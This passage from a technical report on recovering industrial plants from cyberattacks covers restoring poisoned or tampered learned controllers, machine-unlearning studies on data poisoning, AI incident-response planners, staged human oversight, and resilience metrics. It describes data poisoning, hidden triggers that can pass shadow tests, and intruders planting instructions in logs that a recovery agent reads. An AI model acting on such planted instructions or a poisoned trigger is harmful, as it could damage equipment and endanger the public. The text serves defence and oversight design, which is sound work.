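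Engineers can test the repaired agent by replaying the false record, and variations of it, on an isolated copy. Passing shows that the agent resists those inputs, but an attack worded differently may still succeed. The PLC should therefore reject any setting outside fixed limits, whichever account sends it.

### Loss of a cloud-hosted model

A cloud-hosted model usually fails visibly, because requests go unanswered. The cause may be an attack, a cut cable, the operator's decision to isolate the plant, or a change in the vendor's business. Lee expects a correction in the AI market and asks what operators would do if an application disappeared overnight. Dragos advises asking vendors about access to software and continuity of service after a bankruptcy or acquisition.

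The fallback is a local rule or a person, as in any isolation. A small forecasting model can also run on a local computer, but a large language model may need hardware that a utility does not own. An infrastructure owner who only rents access to a model has no copy of it to restore. CISA suggests that operators ask vendors whether their products can run on site or without a constant connection, and under what conditions operators can turn off the AI features.

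When the service comes back, the vendor may have replaced the model with a newer version under the same name, so staff should run their stored test cases before using it. The new version may be better on average but worse at the task they need it for. In that case, they should keep using the fallback until engineers have adapted the system.

### Returning a model to service

Suppose the waterworks has installed a learned controller that sets the pumps' flow every 15 minutes, and staff suspect that somebody has tampered with it. They work through seven steps:

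1. Switch to the PLC's own level rule or to manual control.
2. Freeze learning, so that the model cannot absorb more false data, and save a copy as evidence.
3. Roll back to a signed version whose training data end before the compromise.
4. Trace which sensors, archives and labels supplied data after that date.
5. Retrain on data that staff trust, or try to remove the influence of the rest.
6. Run the model in shadow, where it receives live data and produces commands that no equipment carries out.
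7. Return authority in stages.

Only the switch is urgent. If the January version still fits the plant, staff can postpone retraining and go straight to the shadow run.

During the shadow run, engineers compare the model's commands with those of the fallback and with the plant's limits. Two weeks without an unsafe command is limited evidence of safety. If none of n independent decisions is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe decisions is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Two weeks provide 1,344 decisions, so the rate could still be 0.22 per cent, or about one unsafe command every five days. Replaying a year of trusted past data provides 35,040 decisions and lowers the bound to about one every four months. Consecutive decisions are rarely independent, so the real assurance is weaker, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass both tests. A shadow run also cannot show how the process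 would respond to the model's commands, because the fallback still controls the pumps.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four levels of oversight that can serve as stages in restoring an AI component. In the strictest, people set the goals and limits. In the second, a person has to approve each important action. In the third, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. In the fourth, it runs without routine supervision. They recommend that a person approve each service restoration, and they reserve full automation for routine work and for responses needed faster than people can act.

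In the first week, an operator at the waterworks approves each of the 96 commands a day. In the second and third weeks, the model may set the flow without approval, but the PLC keeps it between 0.9 and 1.1 megalitres an hour. At average demand, even a model that always set the minimum flow would lower the reservoir by only 2.4 megalitres a day. If the reservoir starts nearly full, an operator who checks it every morning therefore has time to intervene. From the fourth week, the model can use the full range again. If a command would exceed a limit at any stage, the model goes back to the shadow run. A controller that acts every second would skip the approval stage and start with narrow limits, because nobody can approve commands that fast.

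### Retraining and unlearning in experiments

Retraining a large model from scratch can take a long time, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effect of selected data from a trained model, which they call machine unlearning. A common method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the bad samples, then trains the model briefly on good ones.

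Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, show why forgetting alone is not enough for a controller. They simulated a distribution grid with ten electric-vehicle chargers and five solar inverters controlled by learned models. Poisoned training labels taught the charging model to draw full power whatever the conditions. They compared several ways to repair the model. Voltage should stay above 0.95 of its nominal value, though even with the clean model it fell slightly below that for 3.5 per cent of the day.

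| Charging model | Power drawn (kW) | Lowest voltage (share of nominal) | Repair time (seconds) | What the repair requires |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Clean | 27 | 0.947 | – | – |
| Poisoned | 500 | 0.929 | – | – |
| Plain unlearning | 115 | 0.944 | About 38 | The poisoned samples |
| Unlearning with physical limits | 27 | 0.947 | 38 | The poisoned samples and a list of limits |
| Rollback and repeated training | 27 | 0.947 | 2 | A clean earlier copy and the date of the attack |
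| Retraining one of four parts | 27 | 0.947 | 39 | A model trained in separate parts from the start |

After plain unlearning, the model no longer reproduced the poisoned outputs, and its accuracy on clean data had nearly recovered. But it still drew more than four times the normal power, and the voltage stayed below the limit all day. Its outputs often broke the rule that power equals voltage times current. Further training on clean data hardly helped.

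The version with physical limits chooses weights W that minimise

−E + λR + μ‖W − W₀‖²

Here E is the error on the poisoned samples, R measures how far the outputs break physical rules, and the last term keeps the weights from moving too far from their starting values W₀. The constants λ and μ set the importance of each term. R is zero while the outputs obey the rules and grows with the square of any excess. For example, if a charger may draw up to 0.4 of its maximum and the model outputs 1.0, the excess is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. A waterworks could similarly penalise outputs that would overfill a tank.

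Rollback was fastest because the attack covered only 50 rounds of training, which left little training to repeat. Haider and colleagues warn that rollback fails if the earlier copy has expired, the attacker has tampered with it, or the grid has changed since. Their figures for how often even the clean model breaks a rule are inconsistent, so the power drawn is the safer comparison. They also tested a filter that clips each output to the nearest permitted value. The filter limits the harm but does not eliminate it, since a poisoned charger could still draw the maximum allowed.

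These results are encouraging, but the attack was crude and the method received samples of the poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them every poisoned sample and up to a tenth of the original computing budget. None consistently matched retraining. In one test on images, the best method raised accuracy from 70 per cent after poisoning to 87 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for retraining. The methods did worse against poison that targeted particular inputs and left general accuracy intact. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights far, and in directions that training on clean data does not reverse. A position paper, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), cites their results to argue that poisoning is an informative test of unlearning, because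 it checks the model's behaviour and not just whether the model repeats particular outputs.

Dividing the training data in advance is more dependable. Engineers train a separate model on each part, or shard, and average their answers. If one shard turns out to be bad, they retrain only that model. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework*, tried this on simulated transformer faults after interference had corrupted some sensor data. The results after repair were:

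| Number of shards | Retraining time (seconds) | Accuracy after repair |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (full retraining) | 445 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 222 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 112 | 84.4% |

With four shards, each model's training data covered too few kinds of fault. The gain also depends on the bad data staying in one shard, since an attacker who alters a little data in every shard forces engineers to retrain every model.

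For a small model like this one, using two shards saves less than four minutes, which hardly matters in a recovery where tracing the data may take days. Shortcuts make more sense when training takes a lot of computation. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) estimates that unlearning about 1,000 samples from a text-summarisation model takes 30–40 minutes on one graphics processor. Most plant models are small enough that an owner should retrain them in full.

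### Robustness compared with recovery

An owner can also try to build a model that works correctly despite bad inputs. The table compares the main ways to do this with the methods of recovery.

| Method | Main cost | What it guarantees | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training: adding altered inputs to the training data | Longer training, sometimes lower accuracy | Nothing formal | The attacker alters inputs in a new way |
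| Input filtering | False alarms and upkeep | Blocks values outside set limits | False values look plausible |
| Certified bounds | Heavy computation for large models | Small input errors cause only limited output errors | Input errors are large, or the model itself is poisoned |
| Rollback | Storage and loss of recent learning | Returns an exact earlier version | The copy is tainted or outdated |
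| Retraining | Computing time and trusted data | Removes all influence of the discarded data | Unidentified bad data remain |
| Unlearning | Less computing than retraining | Usually nothing | The poison is subtle, or the result breaks physical limits |

A certified bound is easiest to see in a linear forecaster, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. If no input is wrong by more than δ, the forecast cannot change by more than

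δ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and input errors of up to 0.05 megalitres an hour, the forecast moves by at most 0.05. If an attacker shifts the first input by 0.4, the forecast moves by 0.2, and the certificate no longer applies because it covers only input errors of up to 0.05. Software can calculate similar bounds for neural networks, but they take more work and are often too loose to be useful. If a model has been poisoned, a certificate guarantees only that small input errors will not change its wrong answers by much.

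The robustness methods in the table protect a sound model while it runs, and the recovery methods replace one that is no longer sound. Which to fund depends on how fast the model can do harm. The waterworks can run without its forecaster for two weeks, so dated, signed copies of the model and a tested retraining procedure are probably the better purchase. A learned controller that acts every second also needs input filtering and hard output limits, because it can damage a pump long before anyone loads a backup.

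## Using AI to speed recovery

After an attack, staff have to restore AI components along with everything else, but AI may also help them with the rest of the recovery. The time it can save depends on which stage it speeds up. The table divides the waterworks' 8.5-hour plan into four stages.

| Stage | Hours in the plan | What AI might do |
|---|---:|---|
| Diagnosis | 2 | Sort alarms, find altered controller logic |
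| Decision | 1 | Propose response steps, choose the order of restoration |
| Repair | 4 | Draft commands or controller code |
| Verification | 1.5 | Test commands on a copy of the system |

Halving the time spent on diagnosis and decision would save an hour and a half. Even if both were instant, 5.5 hours of work would remain, because somebody still has to fit the spare PLC, lift the float switch and measure the water. AI could save a larger share of the recovery time on a power grid, where operators can close many switches remotely within seconds and the slow part is deciding which to close first.

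### Finding what the attacker changed

A language model can group thousands of alarms faster than an operator can read them, but this is only the first step in a diagnosis. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kramer and colleagues in which language models without structured reasoning and tools struggled with complex incidents and needed human help to produce useful results.

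Zhou, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *SRLR*, address the narrower question of whether a PLC still behaves as its engineers intended. Their program records the readings that enter the PLC and the commands that leave it, then searches for a formula that links them. If the waterworks' PLC normally pumps 0.25 × (12 − y) megalitres an hour, where y is the level reading, it should pump 1 megalitre an hour at a reading of 8. If it pumps 0.4 instead, staff know which controller to examine and which rule it has broken.

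The method does not need the PLC's source code, which some operators may withhold even from their security contractors. It identified control logic up to 39 per cent more accurately than earlier methods. However, it works only where equations can describe the logic, and it assumes the sensors are accurate. If an attacker freezes the level reading, the PLC still follows its formula, so the program detects no problem.

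Some malicious code stays dormant until a trigger, such as a date or a certain number of pump starts, so a short test on a workbench can miss it. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) proposes formal verification, which uses mathematical proof rather than a learned model, to find such code and work out its trigger. Engineers could use a similar checker on a PLC program drafted by a language model. They should seldom need such a draft, because loading a known-good backup is quicker, but a draft could help if every backup contains the flaw the attacker used.

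### Planning the response

Most research on AI response planners concerns office networks, where speed matters less than at a waterworks. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, cite an average of 73 days to respond to and recover from an incident. They fine-tuned a fairly small language model on 68,000 examples drawn from security incidents. At each step, the model proposes three actions, simulates the outcome of each, and picks the one with the shortest expected path to recovery. Recovery is complete when staff have contained the attack, assessed it, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system and restored service.

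On logs from published incidents, the planner needed an average of 13.5 actions, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three general models. The planner needed 25.7 without the extra training and 20.9 without the simulated outcomes. These figures count actions rather than hours, so unplugging a cable counts the same as rebuilding a server. Developers have since released much stronger general models.

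The simulated outcomes are meant to filter out hallucinations, here meaning plausible actions that do not advance recovery. If each of N proposals has an independent chance h of being a hallucination, the chance that they all are is hᴺ, or 2.7 per cent for three proposals with h = 0.3. In the experiment, the hallucination rate fell more slowly than this as N grew. Hammar and colleagues suspect that they simulated too few outcomes, though proposals from the same model may also share mistakes. They recommend that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out.

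They also compared their planner with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. The two methods recovered about equally fast in two simulated incidents, but reinforcement learning needed a simulator to train in and 10–20 minutes of training for each incident.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, also had the model predict the next alerts and revise its explanation of the attack when the actual alerts differed. Their planner recovered up to 23 per cent faster than general models. Speed was again measured by the number of actions, and another language model graded the results. Planning five actions took about 20 minutes. The researchers also instructed the model that a completed stage of recovery can never become incomplete, so a wrong action in its simulations can waste time but cannot undo earlier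 progress. In a real pump house, however, a wrong command can flood the motors.

Newer designs try out commands on a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) reports recovery in about 90 per cent of runs on a small network with five servers, compared with less than 75 per cent for general models. Its recovery times leave out planning and verification. Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, measured the planning time too, on a network with 33 components:

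| Attack | Planner | Planning and checking (minutes) | Carrying out the plan (seconds) | Success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simplest | Their design | 80 | 44 | 90% |
| Simplest | GPT-5.5 | 29 | 67 | 72% |
| Most complex | Their design | 107 | 144 | 86% |
| Most complex | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 | 145 | 60% |

For the simplest attack, the design takes 51 minutes longer to plan but succeeds in 18 more cases out of 100. It therefore saves time on average only if a failed recovery adds more than 51 / 0.18 = 283 minutes. For the most complex attack, the threshold is about 100 minutes. The experiment measured success on the twin as well, so it does not show how the commands would work on a real network that differs from the twin.

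### Choosing the order in which to restore a grid

After a blackout, operators cannot reconnect everyone at once. Power needs an intact path to each customer, and every new load can overload a line or pull the voltage too low. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, use several language-model agents to choose the order. Conventional software first lists the possible actions, such as reconnecting a customer, closing a switch, repairing a line or starting a local generator. It then ranks them by

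S = 0.40 × O + 0.25 × U + 0.35 × C

Here O is the load the action restores immediately, weighted by priority, U is the extra load it brings within reach, and C is 1 if the customer is critical and 0 otherwise. With invented values, reconnecting a hospital with O = 0.5 scores 0.20 + 0.35 = 0.55. Closing a switch that brings 3 units of load within reach scores 0.75, so it ranks higher.

The agents combine the top-ranked actions into four to six plans, and the software tests each plan with a standard power-flow calculation. It rejects any action that would overload a line or move the voltage outside 0.95–1.05 times its nominal value. It carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then plans again. If an agent's answer is unusable, the software chooses by a fixed rule instead.

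The table gives the average priority-weighted load that each method restored in 25 simulated outages on a grid with 118 connection points.

| Method | After 10 actions | After 15 actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several language-model agents | 3.23 | 4.63 |
| Tree search, which simulates many sequences | 2.47 | 4.47 |
| One language model | 2.26 | 3.32 |
| Better of two reinforcement learners | 2.18 | 3.48 |

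The single language model did worse than tree search on all three test grids, so using a language model is no advantage in itself. The agents' lead over tree search shrank to 4 per cent after 15 actions, and a 15-action run took 48 minutes. Repairing a line counted as one action, the same as closing a switch, although a repair crew may need hours. The test did not include an attacker interfering with the restoration.

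Once trained, a reinforcement learning policy can choose actions quickly. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) scores policies by the power they restore, minus penalties for energy losses and broken operating limits. Because a penalty only lowers the score, a policy may still break a limit when doing so restores enough load. A power-flow check before each action prevents this.

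The larger difficulty is that an attack can change the grid. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026) notes that earlier policies need extensive retraining when the network layout, renewable supply or loads change, and proposes a method that adapts more easily. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) says that accurate models of a real grid are hard to obtain.

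A more cautious design keeps the language model out of the decision. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), a conventional optimiser chooses which grid sensors to restore. The language model explains the plan and answers operators' questions, such as which zone still needs work. If the language model fails, operators still have the plan.

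### Fast local controllers and a slower planner

Planning for a whole system takes time, so some designs let local controllers act first. Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, built one such system, TOLERANCE, for an online service that runs copies on several machines. A controller on each machine uses intrusion alerts to estimate the chance that its copy is compromised, and replaces the copy when that chance passes a threshold. A central controller removes crashed machines and decides when to add new ones. To tolerate f failed or compromised copies while k others restart, the service needs at least 2f + 1 + k copies, or four when f and k are both one.

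Suppose a controller estimates a 10 per cent chance that a copy is compromised, and a burst of alerts is nine times as likely from a compromised copy as from a healthy one. One burst raises the estimate to 50 per cent and a second raises it to 90 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the controller would replace the copy after the second burst.

In tests with ten types of intrusion on an emulated network, recovery began an average of 1.4 minutes after a compromise. Systems that restarted copies on a schedule took about four to nine minutes to start recovery. These times exclude the recovery itself, which the model assumes finishes within a minute. That assumption is realistic for software that a fresh copy can replace, perhaps including SCADA servers, but not for a PLC that a technician has to rewire.

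Cardenas proposes dividing the work differently for physical systems. At the lower level, the Simplex architecture, which includes a simple fallback controller, uses control theory to keep the process safe. At the upper level, an AI planner decides where the process should go next, because preset safe areas may no longer be safe when an attack comes. In his drone example, an AI agent analyzes the camera image, assesses the risk of landing in each place, and proposes landing zones with coordinates and a reason for each.

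An AI recovery planner is a research proposal, not a tested plant design, but it could help the waterworks in the 15 minutes between the inlet valve closing and the treatment basin filling. If the planned overflow channel is blocked, the planner could look for another outlet or suggest how far to slow the treatment works. The response planner that takes 20 minutes to plan five actions would be too slow, because the basin would overflow before it finished. The PLC's fixed limits would still apply to the AI planner's suggestions.

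### Risks of giving AI authority

A recovery agent needs the passwords and permissions that an intruder wants, so it becomes a target. Hammar and Stadler put their controllers in a protected part of each machine. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models the two-level scheme as a game in which the attacker can see what the controllers observe, but it assumes that the attacker cannot reach the central controller. That assumption is harder to defend for a language-model agent, because the agent reads logs in which an intruder may have planted instructions. The owner can reduce the risk by letting the agent only read and propose, while a separate program carries out commands from a short approved list.

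As with the tank's inlet valve, an attacker can trigger automatic recovery. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that a flood of false alerts could trigger needless recoveries in TOLERANCE. Suppose each automatic restart stops the waterworks' pumps for 15 minutes. The pumps can deliver 1.25 megalitres an hour and the town uses 1, so they can be off for at most a fifth of the time, which allows one restart every 75 minutes. If restarts become more frequent, staff should take over, as they would after a second alarm at the tank.

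Small error rates add up over a long repair. Gao and colleagues' twin-based planner typically takes six actions per component. If each action has an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, all six are right only 89 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of repairing ten pumping stations without a mistake is about 30 per cent. People make mistakes too, especially at night, so an owner should compare the planner with the plant's staff on the same exercises. But an agent can repeat one mistake at every station within minutes, so staff should check the first station before the agent starts on the second. A power-flow check cannot detect a repair crew working on the line the agent is about to energise.

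Isolation cuts off a recovery agent that runs in the cloud, as Chowdhury and Li's agents do. A smaller model on a local computer avoids this. Hammar and colleagues' planner normally looks up current threats online. Without those look-ups, it needed 14.7 actions instead of 13.5, only 9 per cent more. The local computer still needs its own protection, power and backup.

Finally, faster planning may only move the delay to verification. With Gao and colleagues' planner, planning and checking already take far longer than carrying out commands, and human checking can take even longer. If the agent proposes six commands for each of ten stations and an engineer needs five minutes to check each command, the review takes five hours.

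The best remedy is to do more of the work before an attack. Engineers can build the digital twin, test common repairs on it and approve them in advance, so that only departures from those repairs need a full review. AI can also help keep written recovery plans current. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes research that uses language models for this because staff turnover and poor records of old equipment make the plans hard to maintain. Mistakes in the models' drafts matter less before an attack, when engineers have weeks to find them.

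### What to automate

The right level of authority depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how long the process can wait for a person.

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Group alarms, compare programs with known-good copies | AI | It changes nothing in the plant |
| Block a vendor's remote access | AI, and staff can reverse it | A mistake costs little |
| Restart one of several duplicate servers | Automatic controller, with a limit on restarts | The other copies keep working |
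| Reload a PLC, restart a pump, energise a line | AI proposes and a person approves | A mistake can damage equipment or injure someone |
| Change a safety limit | Engineers | A mistake removes the last protection |
| Close the tank's inlet within seconds | Float switch | Neither a person nor an AI planner is fast enough |

Waiting for approval does the waterworks little harm. If an operator takes ten minutes to review a command while the pumps are off, the reservoir loses 0.17 megalitres of the 9 it holds above its reserve, so there is little reason to let an agent restart the pumps by itself.

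Approval delays matter more during a grid restoration. If an operator takes two minutes to approve each of 15 switching actions, customers at the end of the sequence wait an extra half hour. The operator could instead approve several actions at once, after confirming by radio that no crew is working on the affected lines. The software would then carry out the actions in order and stop if a voltage or load differed from the forecast by more than a set amount.

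## Measuring recovery

An owner who has bought spare controllers, tested the backups or installed an AI planner needs to know whether the plant now recovers faster. In one well-known checklist, experts rate how well an organisation prepares for, absorbs, recovers from and adapts to attacks, with separate ratings for its equipment, information, decision-making and social structure. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) finds that such ratings offer guidance but do not allow objective comparison between systems. Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, don't help much either, because they focus on getting in and on whether anyone notices.

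The alternative is to record how much service the plant delivers during an attack or test and calculate figures from the resulting performance curve.

### Five measures of one outage

The table applies five common measures to the example attack plotted at the start. In that attack, output falls from 1 megalitre an hour to 0.3, begins to improve after four hours, and levels off at 0.9 at hour ten, with one pump still broken.

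| Measure | Definition | Example station | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | Time until service returns to a chosen level | 10 hours to reach 90% | How bad the outage was in the meantime |
| Lowest level | Least service at any moment | 0.3 megalitres an hour | How long it lasted |
| Level regained | Service once the curve is flat again | 0.9 megalitres an hour | How long it took |
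| Lost service | Shortfall added up over time | 6.6 megalitres in 24 hours | Whether the loss was deep and short or shallow and long |
| Area ratio | Service delivered divided by normal service over the same period | 0.725 over 24 hours | The same, and the result depends on the period |

The time to recover depends heavily on what level of output counts as recovered. An owner who sets the level at 80 per cent of normal output can report a recovery time of nine hours, but one who sets it at 100 per cent cannot report a time because output has not fully returned to normal.

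If F(t) is the service at time t and F_N is the normal level, the lost service between times t₀ and t₁ is

lost service = ∫ (F_N − F(t)) dt

Earthquake engineers often draw this loss as a "resilience triangle", usually traced to Bruneau and colleagues in 2003. In it, service drops at once by a depth D and returns in a straight line over a time T, so the loss is the area of the triangle, ½ × D × T. For a drop of 0.7 megalitres an hour and a recovery time of ten hours, this gives 3.5 megalitres. The example station loses 5.2 megalitres in those ten hours, because service does not improve for the first four and is not fully restored by the end. The triangle also gives 3.5 megalitres for a drop of 0.1 megalitres an hour that takes 70 hours to repair.

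The area ratio turns the loss into a number between 0 and 1, which makes plants of different sizes easier to compare. But it rises as the measurement period gets longer. The example station scores 0.48 over ten hours, 0.725 over a day and 0.875 over a week, even though its broken pump never restarts. An owner who waits until after the attack to set the measurement period can therefore raise the score by choosing a longer one.

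The owner also has to choose which service to measure. Ligo and colleagues recommend measuring how well a system accomplishes its purpose rather than its technical output. They describe a military simulation in which an attack halved the systems' performance but had no significant effect on the mission. By that standard, the waterworks scores a perfect 1.0 for the first day even though its reservoir is draining. The owner should therefore record the flow at the taps, the pumps' output and the volume of water in the reservoir.

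### A model of damage and repair

An area ratio also says little about why a plant did well or badly. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, try to separate the causes with a model of two opposing forces. Malware pulls the service down, and "bonware" pushes it back up. Bonware is their name for everything in a system that resists an attack or repairs its effects, from defensive software to a cooling system that is slow to overheat. The model is

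dF/dt = B × (F_N − F) − M × F

M is the damage rate and B is the recovery rate. Damage is proportional to the service that remains, since an attacker cannot stop a pump that has already stopped. Repair is proportional to the service that is missing. With constant M and B, the service moves towards a steady level at which the two forces balance:

F∞ = F_N × B / (M + B)

If M is 0.3 per hour and B is 0.1, the service settles at a quarter of its normal level. It approaches that level faster when either rate is larger, because the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−(M+B)t). With these values, the gap shrinks by almost two-thirds every two and a half hours.

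At the steady level, the fraction of normal service lost is (F_N − F∞) / F_N = M / (M + B), or 0.75 in this example. The paper's equation mistakenly divides by F∞ instead of F_N on the left-hand side, which would give 3, but the sentence explaining it describes the correct version.

Kott and colleagues also offer a random version of their model, in which malware and bonware succeed at unpredictable moments and each success removes or restores a random share of the service. They prove that although the resulting curves are jagged and look more like those of a real incident, the average of many such curves approaches the smooth curve.

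That average can hide how far service falls in a single incident. Suppose one attack cuts a station's output to 0.1 at hour three and another cuts it to 0.1 at hour eight, with output at 0.9 the rest of the time. The average of the two curves never falls below 0.5. An owner should therefore find the lowest level of each incident before averaging the curves.

### Three plants with similar scores

Suppose an attack on a pumping station lasts six hours and the owner measures the service over 24 hours. Repair begins as soon as the attack does. The first row of the table uses the rates above. In the second row the owner has doubled the recovery rate, and in the third halved the damage rate.

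| Plant | M (per hour) | B (per hour) | Area ratio | Lowest level | Hours from end of attack to 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 19.2 |
| Faster recovery | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 8.7 |
| Less damage | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 15.4 |

The two improved plants have almost the same area ratio, so an owner needs more than that number to choose between them. The plant with less damage never falls below half of its normal service, which would suit a hospital that needs at least half of its usual supply at all times. The plant with faster recovery is back at 90 per cent almost seven hours sooner, so a town with a large reservoir and a strict deadline for restarting the pumps would choose that one.

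The recovery rate affects the lowest level here because repair goes on during the attack. If staff can start repairs only once the attack is over, the division is cleaner:

| Plant | Area ratio | Lowest level | Hours from end of attack to 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.58 | 0.17 | 21.2 |
| Faster recovery | 0.70 | 0.17 | 10.6 |
| Less damage | 0.71 | 0.41 | 17.8 |

Faster recovery now does not affect the lowest level, and the area ratios are still nearly equal. In this version, M measures robustness, meaning the ability to absorb an attack, and B measures resilience.

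A 24-hour measurement can also miss a failure. In the first table, the original plant is at 89 per cent of normal service when the measurement ends. If it supplies the example reservoir, which was full at the start, 3.5 megalitres remain at that point, just above the firefighting reserve of 3. The pumps still deliver slightly less than the town uses, so at about hour 30 the level drops below the reserve and the plant fails its requirement. Either improvement would have prevented this failure.

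### The vehicle experiments

Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, fitted the model to data from a simulated military vehicle. They connected real electronic control units from a Toyota security testbed to a video game engine that simulated the six-wheeled vehicle. An automated driver steered it along a simulated course of about 151 kilometres with roads, hills and rough ground.

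In the attack, software imitated malware that prevented the controller of the engine's cooling fan from switching the fan off. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which takes away roughly a quarter of the torque available to the wheels, so the vehicle burned more fuel. A simulated defence monitored the coolant temperature and waited to confirm that a change was more than a brief anomaly. It then reloaded the controller's firmware, which took the controller offline for 20 seconds. Each run lasted 800 seconds, and the service measured was fuel efficiency compared with a run without an attack.

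| | First run | Second run |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack begins (seconds) | 283 | 619 |
| Efficiency begins to fall (seconds) | 307 | 669 |
| Recovery begins (seconds) | 408 | 774 |
| Loss of area | 10.76% | 11.42% |
| Fitted damage rate M (per second) | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Fitted recovery rate B (per second) | 0.048 | 0.046 |

The two runs gave nearly the same rates, although the attacks came at different points on the course. This is consistent with M and B describing the vehicle and the attack rather than when the attack happened, but two runs of one attack are little evidence.

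The fitted rates also imply that efficiency fell to about 45 per cent of normal, a much deeper drop than an 11 per cent loss of area suggests. In the first run, the vehicle took only about 36 seconds to return to 90 per cent once recovery began, but by then 125 seconds had passed since the start of the attack. A designer who wants to shorten the disruption should therefore work on detection first. Neither M nor B includes the delay before recovery, because Ellis and colleagues set B to zero until the damage stops. The second run ended 26 seconds after recovery began, when efficiency was only 83 per cent according to the fitted model.

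These experiments were very different from an attack on a power station or a waterworks. They used no real malware, and the vehicle and fan controller existed only in software. Experts found the data similar to what real systems would produce, according to Ellis and colleagues, who planned to repeat the experiments with an actual vehicle.

The model's shape may also be wrong for a plant, because it assumes that repair is fastest when most of the service is missing. A crew that restarts one pump every two hours restores service in steps at a constant rate, after a long period without improvement while it looks for the cause. Reloading the vehicle's firmware took 20 seconds, while the waterworks' plan allows four hours to restore the equipment and another hour and a half for checks.

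Even when the model fits well, its rates may be unreliable, because very different combinations of rates can produce nearly the same curve. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, generated artificial data from known rates that changed steadily over time, then tried to estimate those rates from the average of ten runs. The fitted curve followed the data well, but the estimate of how quickly the damage rate declined was 77 times too high, and the estimate of how quickly the recovery rate grew was more than 120 times too high.

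In the simplest case, different values of M and B can give the same steady level. The level is 0.25 if M is 0.3 and B is 0.1, and also if M is 0.6 and B is 0.2, so someone who saw only the flat part of the curve could not tell which values produced it. An owner can use the model to compare designs on paper, but after an incident should report the times and levels that staff observed, and treat M and B as estimates.

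### Recovery that lasts

None of the five measures in the first table shows whether a recovery lasts. If an intruder is still in the network, the pumps may restart at hour five and stop again at hour six, but the time to recover would still be five hours.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define resilience as a pair of requirements. They use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements about how a quantity changes over time. If φ is a condition such as "the station pumps at least 0.9 megalitres an hour", their requirement is

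¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

If φ is false, it must become true within a time α and then stay true for at least a time β. Chen and colleagues call the first requirement recoverability and the second durability. The score has two numbers, one for how long before the deadline α the system recovered and one for how much longer than β the recovery lasted. A negative number means that the system did not meet that requirement.

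If the waterworks sets α at nine hours and β at 24, and reaches 0.9 megalitres an hour at hour ten and stays there for three days, it scores (−1, 48). If it recovers at hour five but fails again after 12 hours, it scores (4, −12). The method ranks neither score above the other because each fails one part. Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers separate and leave the choice to whoever uses the result. A pair that passes both parts, such as (1, 1), ranks above any pair that fails one, however large the failing pair's other number is.

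The requirement considers only the first recovery. If the pumps restart at hour five, stop at hour six, and run reliably from hour eight, the station fails the requirement, although it would pass a looser rule that it must be running steadily by hour nine. The stricter rule suits a plant under attack because a recovery that lasts only an hour suggests that staff missed something.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a drone delivered packages to two rooftops, with α and β both set at four seconds. It met the requirement for the second delivery 0.2 seconds late, then kept to it for 65 seconds longer than necessary. In the second, random shoves repeatedly scattered a flock of 30 simulated birds. The flock was required to always come back together within a minute. It had 30 seconds to start satisfying this rule but took 269. Chen and colleagues conclude that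 both systems are resilient overall, but the flock's result is weak support for that conclusion because it missed the limit by about four minutes.

The method can give a negative score because the recording ends. In one result, the drone never flew too high, yet one version of the test gave it a worst score of (4, −4) for height. At the last recorded moment, no time remained in which the drone could show durability. An owner who wants to prove that a recovery lasts 24 hours has to keep recording for 24 hours after the service returns.

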